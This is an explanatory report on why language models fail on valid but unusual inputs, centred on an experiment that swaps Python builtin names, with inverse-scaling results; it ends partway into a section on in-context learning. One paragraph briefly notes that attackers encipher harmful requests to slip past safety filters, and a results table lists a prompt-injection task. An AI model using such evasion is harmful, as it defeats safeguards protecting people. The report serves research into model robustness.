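# Why language models fail on valid inputs that are unlike their training data

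## What makes a valid input unusual for a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, for example by answering a question or completing a half-written program. Developers train it on an enormous collection of existing writing and code, and it does best on inputs that resemble that collection. A model can fail on an input that breaks no rules and looks easy to a person, because similar inputs were rare or absent in its training data. The standard example is a Python file that swaps the names of two predefined functions. Models have tended to keep using both names in their usual sense after the swap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the abilities of current systems as "jagged" because they excel on difficult tests but fail at some basic tasks.

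### How developers train a language model

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word, in the definition that *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) uses. The first and longest phase of training, pre-training, repeats one exercise over a vast number of tokens. The model receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The quantity that the procedure tries to reduce is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ it is

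$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to token $x_t$ after all the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and a token to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Training lowers the average over the whole collection, so a pattern found in a million documents moves the weights far more often than a pattern found in ten.

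After pretraining, developers post-train the model. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue training it on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs and receives higher rewards for better ones. The rewards may come from human preferences or, for mathematics and code, from an automatic check of whether the answer is correct.

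Developers also used reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before the final answer. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested an early reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, soon after its release, when users could see how many tokens the chain contained but not the tokens themselves. Each token the model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one, so an intermediate step that states an unusual fact outright can change everything after it.

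A coding agent is a language model with added software that lets it edit files, run programs and revise its work over many steps. It can run an unusual program and observe the result, which a model on its own would have to predict.

### The training distribution and the unusual but valid input

The training distribution describes how likely different texts are to occur in a model's training data. A valid but unusual input follows all the relevant rules and has a definite right answer, but is improbable under that distribution.

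Shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet, are a good example. People use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers on web forums, and it is over 100 times more common in Internet text than a shift of 12, although a shift of 12 is no more complicated to undo. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, the same sentence in both ciphers. It correctly decoded the shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but decoded the shift of 12 as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

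Slight changes to the request can create a different kind of problem. If the user asks for the letters of a sentence to be shifted twelve places but gives no direction, the request is ambiguous and two answers are defensible. A shift of twelve places in which *a* becomes *n* contradicts itself, so the input is invalid and has no right answer. Decoding a message enciphered with a random secret key as long as the message is hard for everyone. If the shift equals the sender's house number, the model lacks a fact that skill can't supply. We learn little about the training distribution from a failure in any of these cases.

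Inputs built by an attacker are harder to separate from unusual valid ones, because attackers often exploit unusualness. Someone might encipher a harmful request to get it past a safety filter, and *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) treats "jailbreak" prompts of this general sort as one more departure from the training distribution. The difference is that an attacker searches for inputs that make the model misbehave, whereas an unusual but valid input can turn up in anyone's work. The failure rate on an attacker's inputs is therefore a poor guide to ordinary use.

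A model can still succeed on an unusual input. o1 scored 99.9% on forming acronyms from the second letter of each word, a rare variant of a common exercise, and 100% on forming them from first letters. However, McCoy and colleagues found that it used far more tokens on the rare variant. Rarity is a property of the input relative to the training data, and it may lead to errors, extra computation, or neither.

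### Why "outside the training distribution" is hard to pin down

Checking whether a text appears in the training data is a poor test of whether it is unusual, because almost no text longer than a phrase appears there. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, searched the Pile, an open training collection of 334 billion tokens, for strings from Reddit posts and scientific papers written after it was compiled. Only 5% of two-token strings were missing, compared with 98% of ten-token strings and 100% of hundred-token strings. This test would place almost every prompt of a few sentences outside the distribution, including the many that models handle without difficulty.

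However, the presence of individual words in the training data does not always explain how well a model performs. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares models that were each trained on 60 billion tokens from one of three web collections. Each collection contained at least 99.98% of the vocabulary of ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, yet the models' scores ranged from 61% to 74%.

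*LUNA* (2023) gives the usual rule, under which an input $x$ counts as inside the distribution if $P(x) \ge \lambda$ and as outside otherwise, but cautions that conventional ideas of distribution shift fit language models poorly. One problem with the rule is that the probability of a text shrinks with its length. If each token had a one-in-ten chance given the tokens before it, a hundred-token text would have probability $10^{-100}$, however ordinary it was, so no single value of $\lambda$ could separate unusual texts from ordinary long ones. It is more useful to ask which feature of the input is improbable, and whether the right answer depends on that feature.

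*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the task rule, prompt style or tool interface can differ from training, as the input can. It also includes the scoring rule in the distribution on which people evaluate a model. A model may look robust only because a benchmark resembles its pre-training data.

Researchers mostly can't inspect the training data of the leading models, which makes these questions harder to answer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose, and the average was about 41 points out of 100. On the 34 indicators about the resources behind a model, including its training data, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three points. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported results on.

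Disclosure laws have so far changed this only a little. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, using the template issued with the AI Office's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. AIAL, a Dublin research group, found 39 such summaries when enforcement began in August 2026 and thought 20 more were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). No provider named the specific websites it crawls. Most cited Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version. Early filings by OpenAI and Anthropic under a California statute were similarly general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

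### Stand-ins for rarity

Without access to the training data, researchers estimate rarity indirectly, for example from a model's own probabilities. The usual measure is perplexity, which *A Perplexity and Menger Curvature-Based Approach for Similarity Evaluation* (2025) defines as the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. This equals $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the loss given above, and the averaging adjusts for length. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) justifies using perplexity on the grounds that a model that represents its training data reasonably well should assign low likelihood to kinds of statements that are rare in the data. The same study checked this assumption on OLMo, a family of models whose training data are public, and its main findings held when it replaced perplexity with counts of short strings in that data.

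That is decent support, but perplexity has weaknesses here. It is computed with either the model whose mistakes are in question or a substitute. McCoy and colleagues used probabilities from GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, in their tests of GPT-4. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) notes that some image models gave higher likelihood to pictures from outside their training data than to pictures like those inside it. It also proves that if a language model predicts some long enough sequence accurately and confidently, then another sequence exists that has very low perplexity and that the model still gets wrong.

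Perplexity does not help distinguish unusual inputs from ambiguous ones. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity* (2025) compared ambiguous Chinese text with clarified versions of similar length and meaning and found no significant difference in perplexity.

Averaging the loss over all tokens can also hide a short unusual passage. Suppose a 200-token program contains a ten-token line that swaps two function names. If each token in that line has a loss of 6 and every other token has a loss of 1, the line raises the average loss from 1 to 1.25 and the perplexity from 2.7 to 3.5. Ordinary programs probably differ from one another by more than that, yet this line determines what the rest of the file does.

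A second stand-in is the number of times a string appears in open collections of text. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) made this counting practical at scale. Its index sorts all the endings of a text alphabetically and stores their positions, so all occurrences of a string sit in one block and the program only needs to find the block's two ends. The indexes cover 5 trillion tokens in total, and a count on a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. *The COUNT* (2026) released counts of short strings for all of Dolma 3, another open pre-training collection.

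For an open model, counts from whole documents come close to what the model was trained on. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) compared how often pairs of terms occurred together in whole documents with how often they did so in the batches OLMo was trained on, and found the document counts were only slightly higher. For a closed model, researchers have to assume that its training data resemble the open collection they counted.

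Researchers who estimate how often a task appears in training data also have to decide which string represents it. McCoy and colleagues found "in alphabetical order" 95,492 times in C4, an open collection of web text, and "in reverse alphabetical order" 629 times, a ratio of about 150. As the researchers acknowledge, people often sort alphabetically without saying so, so the true ratio may well be larger. Searching for enciphered text directly worked less well, because an enciphered word can match an unrelated string. For example, shifting "stop" back by one letter gives "rsno", which appeared in C4 as the abbreviation of the Royal Scottish National Orchestra.

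For programming languages, a cruder measure is the number of public code repositories. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) counted GitHub projects by topic label and found at least 340 times as many for Python as for any of five obscure languages. Counting by label misses many projects. Sharma and Chopra argue that it misses the same share for every language, so the ratios still hold, which is plausible for gaps this wide but remains an assumption. Repositories also range in size from one file to thousands, and the count doesn't show which code a model's developer filtered out of the training data or what synthetic data it generated for post-training.

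Some researchers avoid relying on proxies for how unusual an input is by creating a small training distribution of their own. *At the Edge of Understanding* describes training a model from scratch on simple machine-written stories that should contain no typing errors, then adding errors to the test inputs. These inputs are almost certainly unlike the training data, but a toy model may behave differently from a large one.

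### Three kinds of deviation

Valid inputs can depart from the training distribution in different ways, and the differences affect what sort of mistake to expect.

A valid input can be unusual because it gives a familiar symbol a new meaning. For example, a prompt might define "+" as multiplication and then ask for 3 + 4, making the correct answer 12. Meanings also change in ordinary language, and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that a negative word may become slang for something good. Developers can retrain a model on newer text to catch up with slang, but not with a definition that holds in a single prompt, since the next prompt may define the symbol differently.

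A valid input can be unusual because it calls for an answer in a form that is rare in the training data. An example is a request for a program that adds two numbers in Brainfuck, a language with only eight commands, all of which operate on a tape of memory cells. The task is familiar, but almost every token of the answer belongs to a language that the model has rarely been trained on.

A valid input can be unusual because it changes one fact in a familiar question. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and the contestant does better to switch. If the doors are glass and the contestant can see the car behind the door she picked, she should keep that door, even though the wording of the puzzle is otherwise nearly the same.

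A model's prior is what it would predict from its training alone, before taking account of the unusual fact in the prompt. The redefined plus sign and the glass doors both conflict with a strong prior, which favours 7 in the first case and switching in the second. The model is therefore likely to make a specific error that looks like a competent answer to the usual question. With Brainfuck, the model has little prior to use, so its errors should be more varied. Some inputs have features of both kinds. A shift of 12 is rare, but the decoded message is ordinary English, for which the prior is very strong, and GPT-4's wrong answer about the apocalypse was a fluent English sentence.

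## The Python builtin-swap experiment

Python supplies every program with a set of predefined functions, or builtins, such as `len` and `print`. Their names are not reserved, so a program can reassign them. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, tested how language models handle code that begins by exchanging two of these names. In their shortest example, the model has to complete this function:

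```python
len, print = print, len

def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

### What the first line does

Normally, `len` counts the items in an object, such as the letters in a word, and `print` displays an object on the screen. When Python runs the first line, it looks up the functions named to the right of the equals sign, first `print` and then `len`. It then assigns them, in that order, to the names on the left. For the rest of the file, calling `len` displays an object and calling `print` counts its items.

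The next line of code starts defining a function, `print_len`, which takes an input `x`. The quoted text under it is a docstring, which describes the function for human readers and doesn't affect what it does. To match the docstring, the function must count the items in `x` and then display the count. After the swap, the code for that is `len(print(x))`. If `x` is "hello", Python first runs `print("hello")`, which returns 5, and then `len(5)`, which displays 5.

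With `len` and `print` swapped, the usual code, `print(len(x))`, fails. If `x` is "hello", `len(x)` displays "hello" and returns `None`, Python's value for the absence of a result. `print`, which now counts items, then raises an error because `None` has no length, so running the program once would expose the mistake.

### Why consistent renaming preserves behaviour

The test relies on a general property of programs. If a programmer replaces a name everywhere it occurs, and the new name doesn't clash with another, the program behaves exactly as before. Computer scientists call two programs that differ only in this way alpha-equivalent. Miceli-Barone and colleagues express the property in terms of permutations of names. Let $f(p)$ be the behaviour of a program $p$, and let $T(g, p)$ be the program that results from applying a permutation $g$ to all the names in $p$. Behaviour is invariant under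 renaming if, for every $g$,

$$f(T(g, p)) = f(p)$$

This holds for a whole program, including the library code that defines its builtins. It fails for a single function taken out of its file, because the definitions of `len` and `print` lie elsewhere and keep their old names. A swap statement in front of the function makes up for this. If $b$ is the function and $s_g$ is the statement that exchanges the names, then

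$$f(s_g;\, T(g, b)) = f(b)$$

The two changes cancel out. If only one is present, for example if the swap statement comes before the original function, the code calls the wrong builtins.

Researchers can therefore generate questions with definite answers automatically. No general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave identically, but a short script can swap two names in a function by looking only at its syntax. The script would miss references to a function made through a string, though Miceli-Barone and colleagues consider these rare for builtins. The original function might also still work after a swap if the two builtins can replace each other, as `list` and `tuple` sometimes can. Such cases are probably too few to affect the results much.

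### How the researchers built the test

In December 2022 Miceli-Barone and colleagues downloaded 559 Python repositories from GitHub that each had at least 100 stars and mentioned an open licence. They drew 1,000 random functions from these, all of which had a docstring and used at least two builtins. For each function they picked two of its builtins at random and wrote a statement that swapped them.

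Each test item has a prompt and two candidate function bodies. The prompt contains the swap statement, the function declaration, and the docstring. The inconsistent body is the programmer's original code, written without the swap. The consistent body is the same code with the two names exchanged. In one item, which swaps `len` and `open`, the original code opens a file with `open(path, 'rb')` and later uses `len(MAGIC_NUMBER)` to work out how many bytes to read. The consistent body has `len(path, 'rb')` and `open(MAGIC_NUMBER)` instead.

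In the main experiment, the models did not write any code. The researchers computed the probability that each model gave to each body as a continuation of the prompt, and counted an item as correct if the consistent body was more probable. They also computed a loss, which shows how strongly the model favoured one body over the other. It depends on the log-odds $\Delta$, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

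$$\Delta = \log \frac{p(\text{inconsistent body} \mid \text{prompt})}{p(\text{consistent body} \mid \text{prompt})}, \qquad \text{loss} = \log\left(1 + e^{\Delta}\right)$$

If the bodies are equally probable, $\Delta$ is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If the inconsistent body is about 20 times as probable, $\Delta$ is 3 and the loss is 3.05. If it is about 400 times as probable, $\Delta$ is 6 and the loss is 6.00. The model gets the item wrong in the last two cases, so they differ in loss but not in accuracy.

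### Results for 31 models

The researchers tested 31 models with 80 million to 175 billion parameters. Every model gave the inconsistent body the higher probability on every item, so accuracy was zero. Guessing would have produced about 50%.

Accuracy could not fall any further, so the comparison between small and large models uses the loss. The table gives the correlation between model size and loss in each family, with both on logarithmic scales. A positive number means that larger models tended to favour the wrong body more strongly. The Spearman correlation depends only on how the models rank by size and loss, while the Pearson correlation also reflects how closely they follow a straight line.

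| Family | Main training material | Models | Parameters (billions) | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Web text | 4 | 0.35 to 175 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| OPT | Mostly English text | 6 | 0.125 to 13 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| InstructGPT | GPT-3, then human-written and human-vetted examples | 4 | 0.35 to 175 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| CodeGen-multi | English text, then several programming languages | 4 | 0.35 to 16 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
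| CodeGen-mono | CodeGen-multi, then Python only | 4 | 0.35 to 16 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| FLAN-T5 | Text, then many language tasks | 5 | 0.08 to 11 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Codex | Code | 2 | 12 and 175 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

GPT-3 and OPT, which learned mainly from ordinary text, got clearly worse as model size increased. CodeGen was nearly flat, and FLAN-T5 fluctuated with large margins of error. Codex improved, but it had only two sizes, and any two points lie on a straight line, so its perfect correlation means very little. The four GPT-3 models would fall into that exact order by chance one time in 24, so that result is also uncertain. InstructGPT adds little independent support because OpenAI made it from GPT-3. Miceli-Barone and colleagues acknowledge that they tested too few sizes per family to draw strong statistical conclusions.

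Further training often made models do worse on the test. The CodeGen-mono models did worse than the CodeGen-multi models they came from, even though they had seen more Python. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3. Two GPT-3.5 models, which OpenAI made by fine-tuning the larger Codex model on demonstrations in English, lost Codex's advantage and did worse than the GPT-3 model of the same size.

The researchers also ran a version with functions that are not builtins, such as those defined in a project or imported from an outside library. They tested only the four GPT-3 models, all of which again favoured the inconsistent code. The larger models did so more strongly, but the losses were smaller than for builtins. One would expect smaller losses if the strength of the error depends on how strongly training has associated a name with its usual function. `print` means the same thing in millions of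 files, while a project's own function may appear in only a few.

### Chat models

The chat models of early 2023 did not report the probabilities of arbitrary texts, so the researchers showed each model both versions of a program and asked which was "more likely to be correct". The model had to reply with only the program's number. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a model that always chose the first program would have scored 50%.

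OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 chose the consistent program less than 4% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Instant and Claude chose it between 10% and 18% of the time, and Claude, presumably the larger of the two, did better. Neither company had published the sizes of these models.

The researchers also discussed `print_len` with two models in longer conversations. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, began with `print(len(x))`. It explained the swap correctly when asked about the first line, but kept returning to `print(len(x))` through several rounds of correction. GPT-4 made the same mistake at first and also explained the swap correctly. When the user asked whether its completion was right, it offered `len(x)`, and when the user questioned that too, it gave `len(print(x))` with a correct explanation. Miceli-Barone and colleagues describe GPT-4 as failing even with hints, but their transcript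 ends with the right answer. The user's questions did suggest that something was wrong, so this success is weak evidence that GPT-4 could handle the swap. It is more telling that both models described the swap accurately and then wrote code that ignored it.

### The size trend and the Inverse Scaling Prize

Inverse scaling means that larger models do worse on a task than smaller ones. The finding attracted attention because larger models usually do better and companies were spending heavily to build them. Miceli-Barone and colleagues used the test format and adapted the evaluation code of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find such tasks.

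The contest drew 99 submissions (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, *Inverse Scaling*, 2023). The organisers tested the entries on unreleased models from Anthropic and DeepMind as well as public ones, to guard against tasks that exploited the quirks of one model family. Contractors also answered a sample of questions from each winning task and agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time. Eleven tasks won third prizes of $5,000 each. The organisers awarded no second or grand prizes, mainly because the entries did not show convincingly enough that failure would matter in the real world.

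McKenzie and colleagues discuss the builtin swap as an example from the wider literature, separate from the eleven winning tasks of the Inverse Scaling Prize. They compare it to one of the winners, Redefine. A typical Redefine question sets π to 462 and asks for its first digit, which is then 4. They place both tasks under "strong prior", one of four causes they propose for inverse scaling. They argue that larger models rely more on what they learned in pre-training and less on the prompt.

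The largest model in the contest had 280 billion parameters. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, ran the eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training computation as the contest's largest model. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each size, except for Prompt Injection, where the figures show loss and lower is better.

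| Task | What the model has to do | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine | Use a symbol or word in a new sense | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Inverse |
| Into the Unknown | Pick the fact that would help answer a question | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Inverse |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern on request | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Inverse |
| Prompt Injection | Copy a command without obeying it | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | Inverse |
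| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without fixing its error | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | Give a famous saying a different ending | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
| NeQA | Answer a question that contains "not" | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
| Modus Tollens | Recognise a valid argument | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | Round to a number of significant figures | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
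| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds and ignore the outcome | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after misleading examples | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Positive |

Four tasks remained inverse, six became U-shaped, meaning that performance fell and then recovered, and one improved throughout. These results are good evidence against extending a downward trend to larger models, but weaker evidence that size solves the problem. On Resisting Correction and Memo Trap, for example, the largest model still did worse than the smallest. The classification of borderline tasks is also debatable, since Prompt Injection counts as inverse even though performance on it improved slightly at the largest size.

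The Redefine result is the most relevant to the builtin swap. Accuracy fell at every step and ended below the 50% expected from guessing. However, a single worked example in the prompt raised the largest model's accuracy from 44.1% to 69.1%, and an example with written reasoning raised it to 71.4%. Examples helped less with the builtin swap in the one case that Miceli-Barone and colleagues report. They showed a GPT-3.5 model two correct functions written after a swap of `len` and `print`, but when a new line swapped `any` and `all`, the model still used them in their normal senses.

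Wei and colleagues suggest that a U-shape appears when a task contains an easier distractor task. In their account, small models can do neither task and guess, medium-sized models do the distractor task, and large models do the real one. The swap results fit only part of this account. Using the names in their usual senses is an obvious distractor, but even the smallest model tested, with 80 million parameters, was wrong on every item. If models guess at some size, that size is smaller than any tested in the experiment.

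Newer studies have also found inverse scaling, usually on a small share of the problems they test. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found it on 115 of 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks.

 

*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) reports results for four families of vision-language models, which take images as well as text. On each of 13 kinds of visual task, larger models did worse than smaller ones in at least three of the families.

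### What the design can and cannot show

Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that language models lack "a deep, abstract understanding of the content they manipulate". They think this makes the models unsuitable for tasks that differ statistically from their training data, and that making the models larger will not fix it alone. They attribute the errors to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on correlations between words that hold in its training data but not elsewhere.

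The experiment shows that the models favoured the familiar code, but not that they ignored the swap statement, because the researchers report no comparison without it. For example, a small model might have log-odds of 8 in favour of the original body without the swap and 6 with it, while a large model might have 14 and 9. The swap statement would then shift the large model more, by 5 instead of 2, but the large model would still have the higher loss. Loss that rises with model size could therefore mean that larger models use the prompt less, or that they use it more but start from a stronger prior, as better-fitted models tend to.

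The original functions also came from popular public repositories, so some models had probably seen those exact functions in training. The test may therefore have partly measured memorization. Memorization can't be the whole explanation, because the models made the same mistake on `print_len`, which the researchers wrote themselves.

The wording of the chat question may also have affected the answers. Asking which program is "more likely to be correct" encourages a quick judgement of plausibility, and a line that swaps `len` and `print` looks like a mistake or a joke. Asking what each program does when it runs would have been a clearer test. Still, a careful reader can work out which program is correct, because only one matches its docstring.

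The researchers argue that the task is relevant in practice because popular libraries redefine builtins. But these libraries usually replace a builtin with something that does a similar job, and hardly any programmer would swap `len` and `open`. The task is better seen as a controlled test than as a sample of real code. Newer tests extend the idea to other symbols. For example, *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) swaps the meanings of plus and minus.

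The claim that human programmers understand these invariances intuitively is plausible, but the study did not test human programmers, so we can't compare their score with the models' score of zero.

The claim that wrong answers show a lack of understanding is harder to defend. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) measures how models respond when variables in a program receive uninformative names. It interprets a similar pattern more cautiously, calling learned associations between words "one plausible contributor" and noting that behavioural results do not directly identify an internal mechanism.

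### Later runs of the swap task

Neither part of the 2023 experiment let the models reason before answering. The main test scored finished code, and the chat test allowed only a number as a reply. In *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Payani (2025) told newer models to reason step by step before choosing. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 1.65% without the reasoning and 1.90% with it. GPT-4.1 nano, another small model, rose from 2.80% to 14.35%. Both remained far below chance, so being unable to reason first does not explain most of the failure in ordinary chat models.

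The same researchers tried to fix this weakness by training on a game between two copies of GPT-4o mini. One copy rewrites a program so that it behaves differently, and the other has to find an input that exposes the difference. Running both programs shows whether the answer is correct. After one round of training on its own successful answers, the second copy scored 5.35% on the swap task without step-by-step reasoning and 2.30% with it. The game contains no builtin swaps, so the improvement suggests a very small general gain in reading unusual code.

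Models trained to reason did far better. DeepSeek-R1, an open model released in January 2025, chose the consistent program 94.0% of the time. The researchers ran it on only a tenth of the test set because of the cost, but sampling error could not explain a gap this large. A version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama model, retrained on R1's outputs, also did much better than the small chat models.

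These results weaken the broad claim that language models are unsuitable for tasks unlike their training data, since R1 is a language model and the swap is still improbable in ordinary code. The narrower claim that size alone is not enough has held up better, although nobody has published the comparison of large models of the same size with and without reasoning training that would settle it. More reasoning does not always help, however. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), which cites the swap study as an early case of inverse scaling, presents tasks on which models become less accurate as they reason for longer.

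No one appears to have published results for the swap task on a model released in 2026. The closest recent evidence comes from Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), who asked models to predict the output of short programs. GPT-5.2 scored 99% on the original questions, but its accuracy fell by 20% to 24% when the researchers altered the inputs. Models in the DeepSeek-R1 family were less accurate overall, at 38% to 67%, but their scores stayed stable when the inputs changed. A newer model's near-perfect score on familiar code is therefore a poor predictor of its performance on the swap.

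## How training favours the familiar answer

Pre-training lowers the average loss over a huge collection of text, so an error counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Mistakes on rare inputs therefore go largely uncorrected. Training also biases a model strongly towards whatever usually comes next, and an unusual fact in the prompt has to overcome that bias.

### Rare errors barely change the loss

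Suppose that some class of unusual inputs makes up one millionth of the training tokens, and that the model loses 10 extra nats on each of them. (A nat is the unit of loss when logarithms are natural.) The average loss rises by

$$0.000001 \times 10 = 0.00001 \text{ nats}$$

An error of 10 nats means the model gave the right token about 22,000 times too little probability. But if the error occurs only once per million tokens, a tiny improvement on a common token can lower the average loss as much as eliminating it would. If commas made up 4% of all tokens, for example, raising the probability of each correct comma from 0.5 to 0.500125 would be enough.

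Training corrects a very bad prediction only somewhat more strongly than a mediocre one. Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a score for every possible token. If the right token has probability $p$, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's score is $p - 1$. The slope is −0.5 when the token has probability 0.5 and close to −1 when it has almost no probability, so the push on the score is only about twice as strong in the second case.

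A model might still handle a builtin swap without having seen one. Python programmers often swap two ordinary variables by writing `a, b = b, a`, and a model that always tracked what each name currently refers to would treat `len` and `print` the same way. But a model that did this only for ordinary variables and gave builtins their usual meaning would have almost exactly the same loss, because the two methods lead to different predictions only in very rare files. Minimising the loss therefore does very little to favour the general method.

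This argument is incomplete because one millionth of a ten-trillion-token collection is still ten million tokens, which seems like enough to learn from. Two groups have tested whether it is by controlling how often some material appeared in the training data, so their results show cause and effect.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. When biographies made up less than a critical share of the data, the models learned almost none of them. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on data that were 20% biographies, still scored near zero after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. Each fact made up only about one eight-millionth of the data, because the biographies covered 320,000 people with five facts each. When the researchers kept only a random subset of the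 biographies, so that each one appeared more often, models memorised more of them in total. The researchers found a similar threshold when models had to learn a procedure, calculating the slope of a line between two points.

Gu and colleagues compare training to packing a knapsack. A model has limited capacity, and it reaches the lowest loss by using each unit of capacity where it reduces the loss most. Learning web text reduces the loss more than learning the biographies does, until the biographies become common enough. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by proving that an idealised learner of fixed capacity does not learn knowledge below some frequency, however many times it has appeared.

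Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, inserted artificial tasks into the pre-training data of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Each example had two arbitrary tokens and a label. In one task the label depended on where the tokens stood in a hidden ordering, and in the other on a kind of addition that wraps round like a clock. They kept half of the 10,000 possible examples out of training, so a model had to learn the rule to do well on them. The frequency of the training examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches.

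The larger models learned the tasks at frequencies where the smaller ones failed. Models also learned a task less well when the researchers kept the total number of examples fixed but delivered them in bursts with longer gaps between them. Huang and colleagues explain this by interference. In a small model, updates from ordinary text overwrite what it has learned about the rare task before the next example arrives. A larger model has already fitted the common material closely, so that material produces weaker updates, and the model has room to retain the rare task.

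In the builtin-swap experiment, by contrast, larger models often did worse. The results probably differ because the inserted tasks had no familiar answer to compete with the correct one. Their tokens were arbitrary, so a model that failed to learn the rule had little else to base an answer on, whereas a model that mishandles a swap has been trained on millions of files that support the wrong code.

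Developers could give rare material more weight in the loss. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) tries this on a toy problem by multiplying each example's loss by the loss itself, so that badly predicted examples count for more. But random noise is also rare and badly predicted, so it gets extra weight too unless developers have some other way to tell it from useful rare examples.

### The prior and the shift

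A weak training signal explains why a model may never learn to handle a rare input, but it doesn't explain the particular mistake. For that it helps to split the log-odds $\Delta$, which compare the familiar code with the correct code, into two parts:

$$\Delta = B - E$$

$B$ is the prior, the log-odds when the prompt has no swap statement. $E$ is the shift, or how much the swap statement lowers the log-odds. The model favours the correct code when $E$ is greater than $B$. The equation is true by definition, so it holds however the model works inside.

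For an ideal predictor, Bayes' rule also gives the size of the shift. If $s$ is the swap statement, $c$ the correct code and $f$ the familiar code, then

$$E = \log \frac{p(s \mid c)}{p(s \mid f)}$$

The shift towards the correct code is large when the swap statement accompanies that code far more often than it accompanies the familiar code. It should be very large here, because hardly anyone writes `len(print(x))` without a swap. But swaps are so rare that a model has almost no examples from which to learn this, while every ordinary file that contains `print(len(x))` strengthens its prior for the familiar code.

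The table shows how this could play out in three models. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

| Illustrative model | Prior $B$ | Shift $E$ | Log-odds $\Delta$ | Odds, familiar to correct | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 9 | 5 | 4 | 55 to 1 | 4.02 |
| Medium | 12 | 6 | 6 | 403 to 1 | 6.00 |
| Large | 13 | 14 | −1 | 1 to 2.7 | 0.31 |

The swap statement reduces the small model's preference for the familiar code over the correct one from a ratio of about 8,100 to 55, but the model still gets the answer wrong. The medium model responds more strongly to the swap, but its error is worse because its prior has grown by 3 and its shift by only 1. The large model gets the answer right even though it has the strongest prior. In general, the loss falls from one size to the next when the shift grows by more than the prior, and rises when it grows by less.

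### When the prompt wins

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues tested whether models follow examples that contradict the usual labels. They gave models worked examples with the labels reversed, so that a favourable film review was labelled "negative", and then asked for the label of a new item. Each prompt had 16 examples per class. The researchers graded answers against the ordinary labels, so a model that followed the reversal would score well below 50%.

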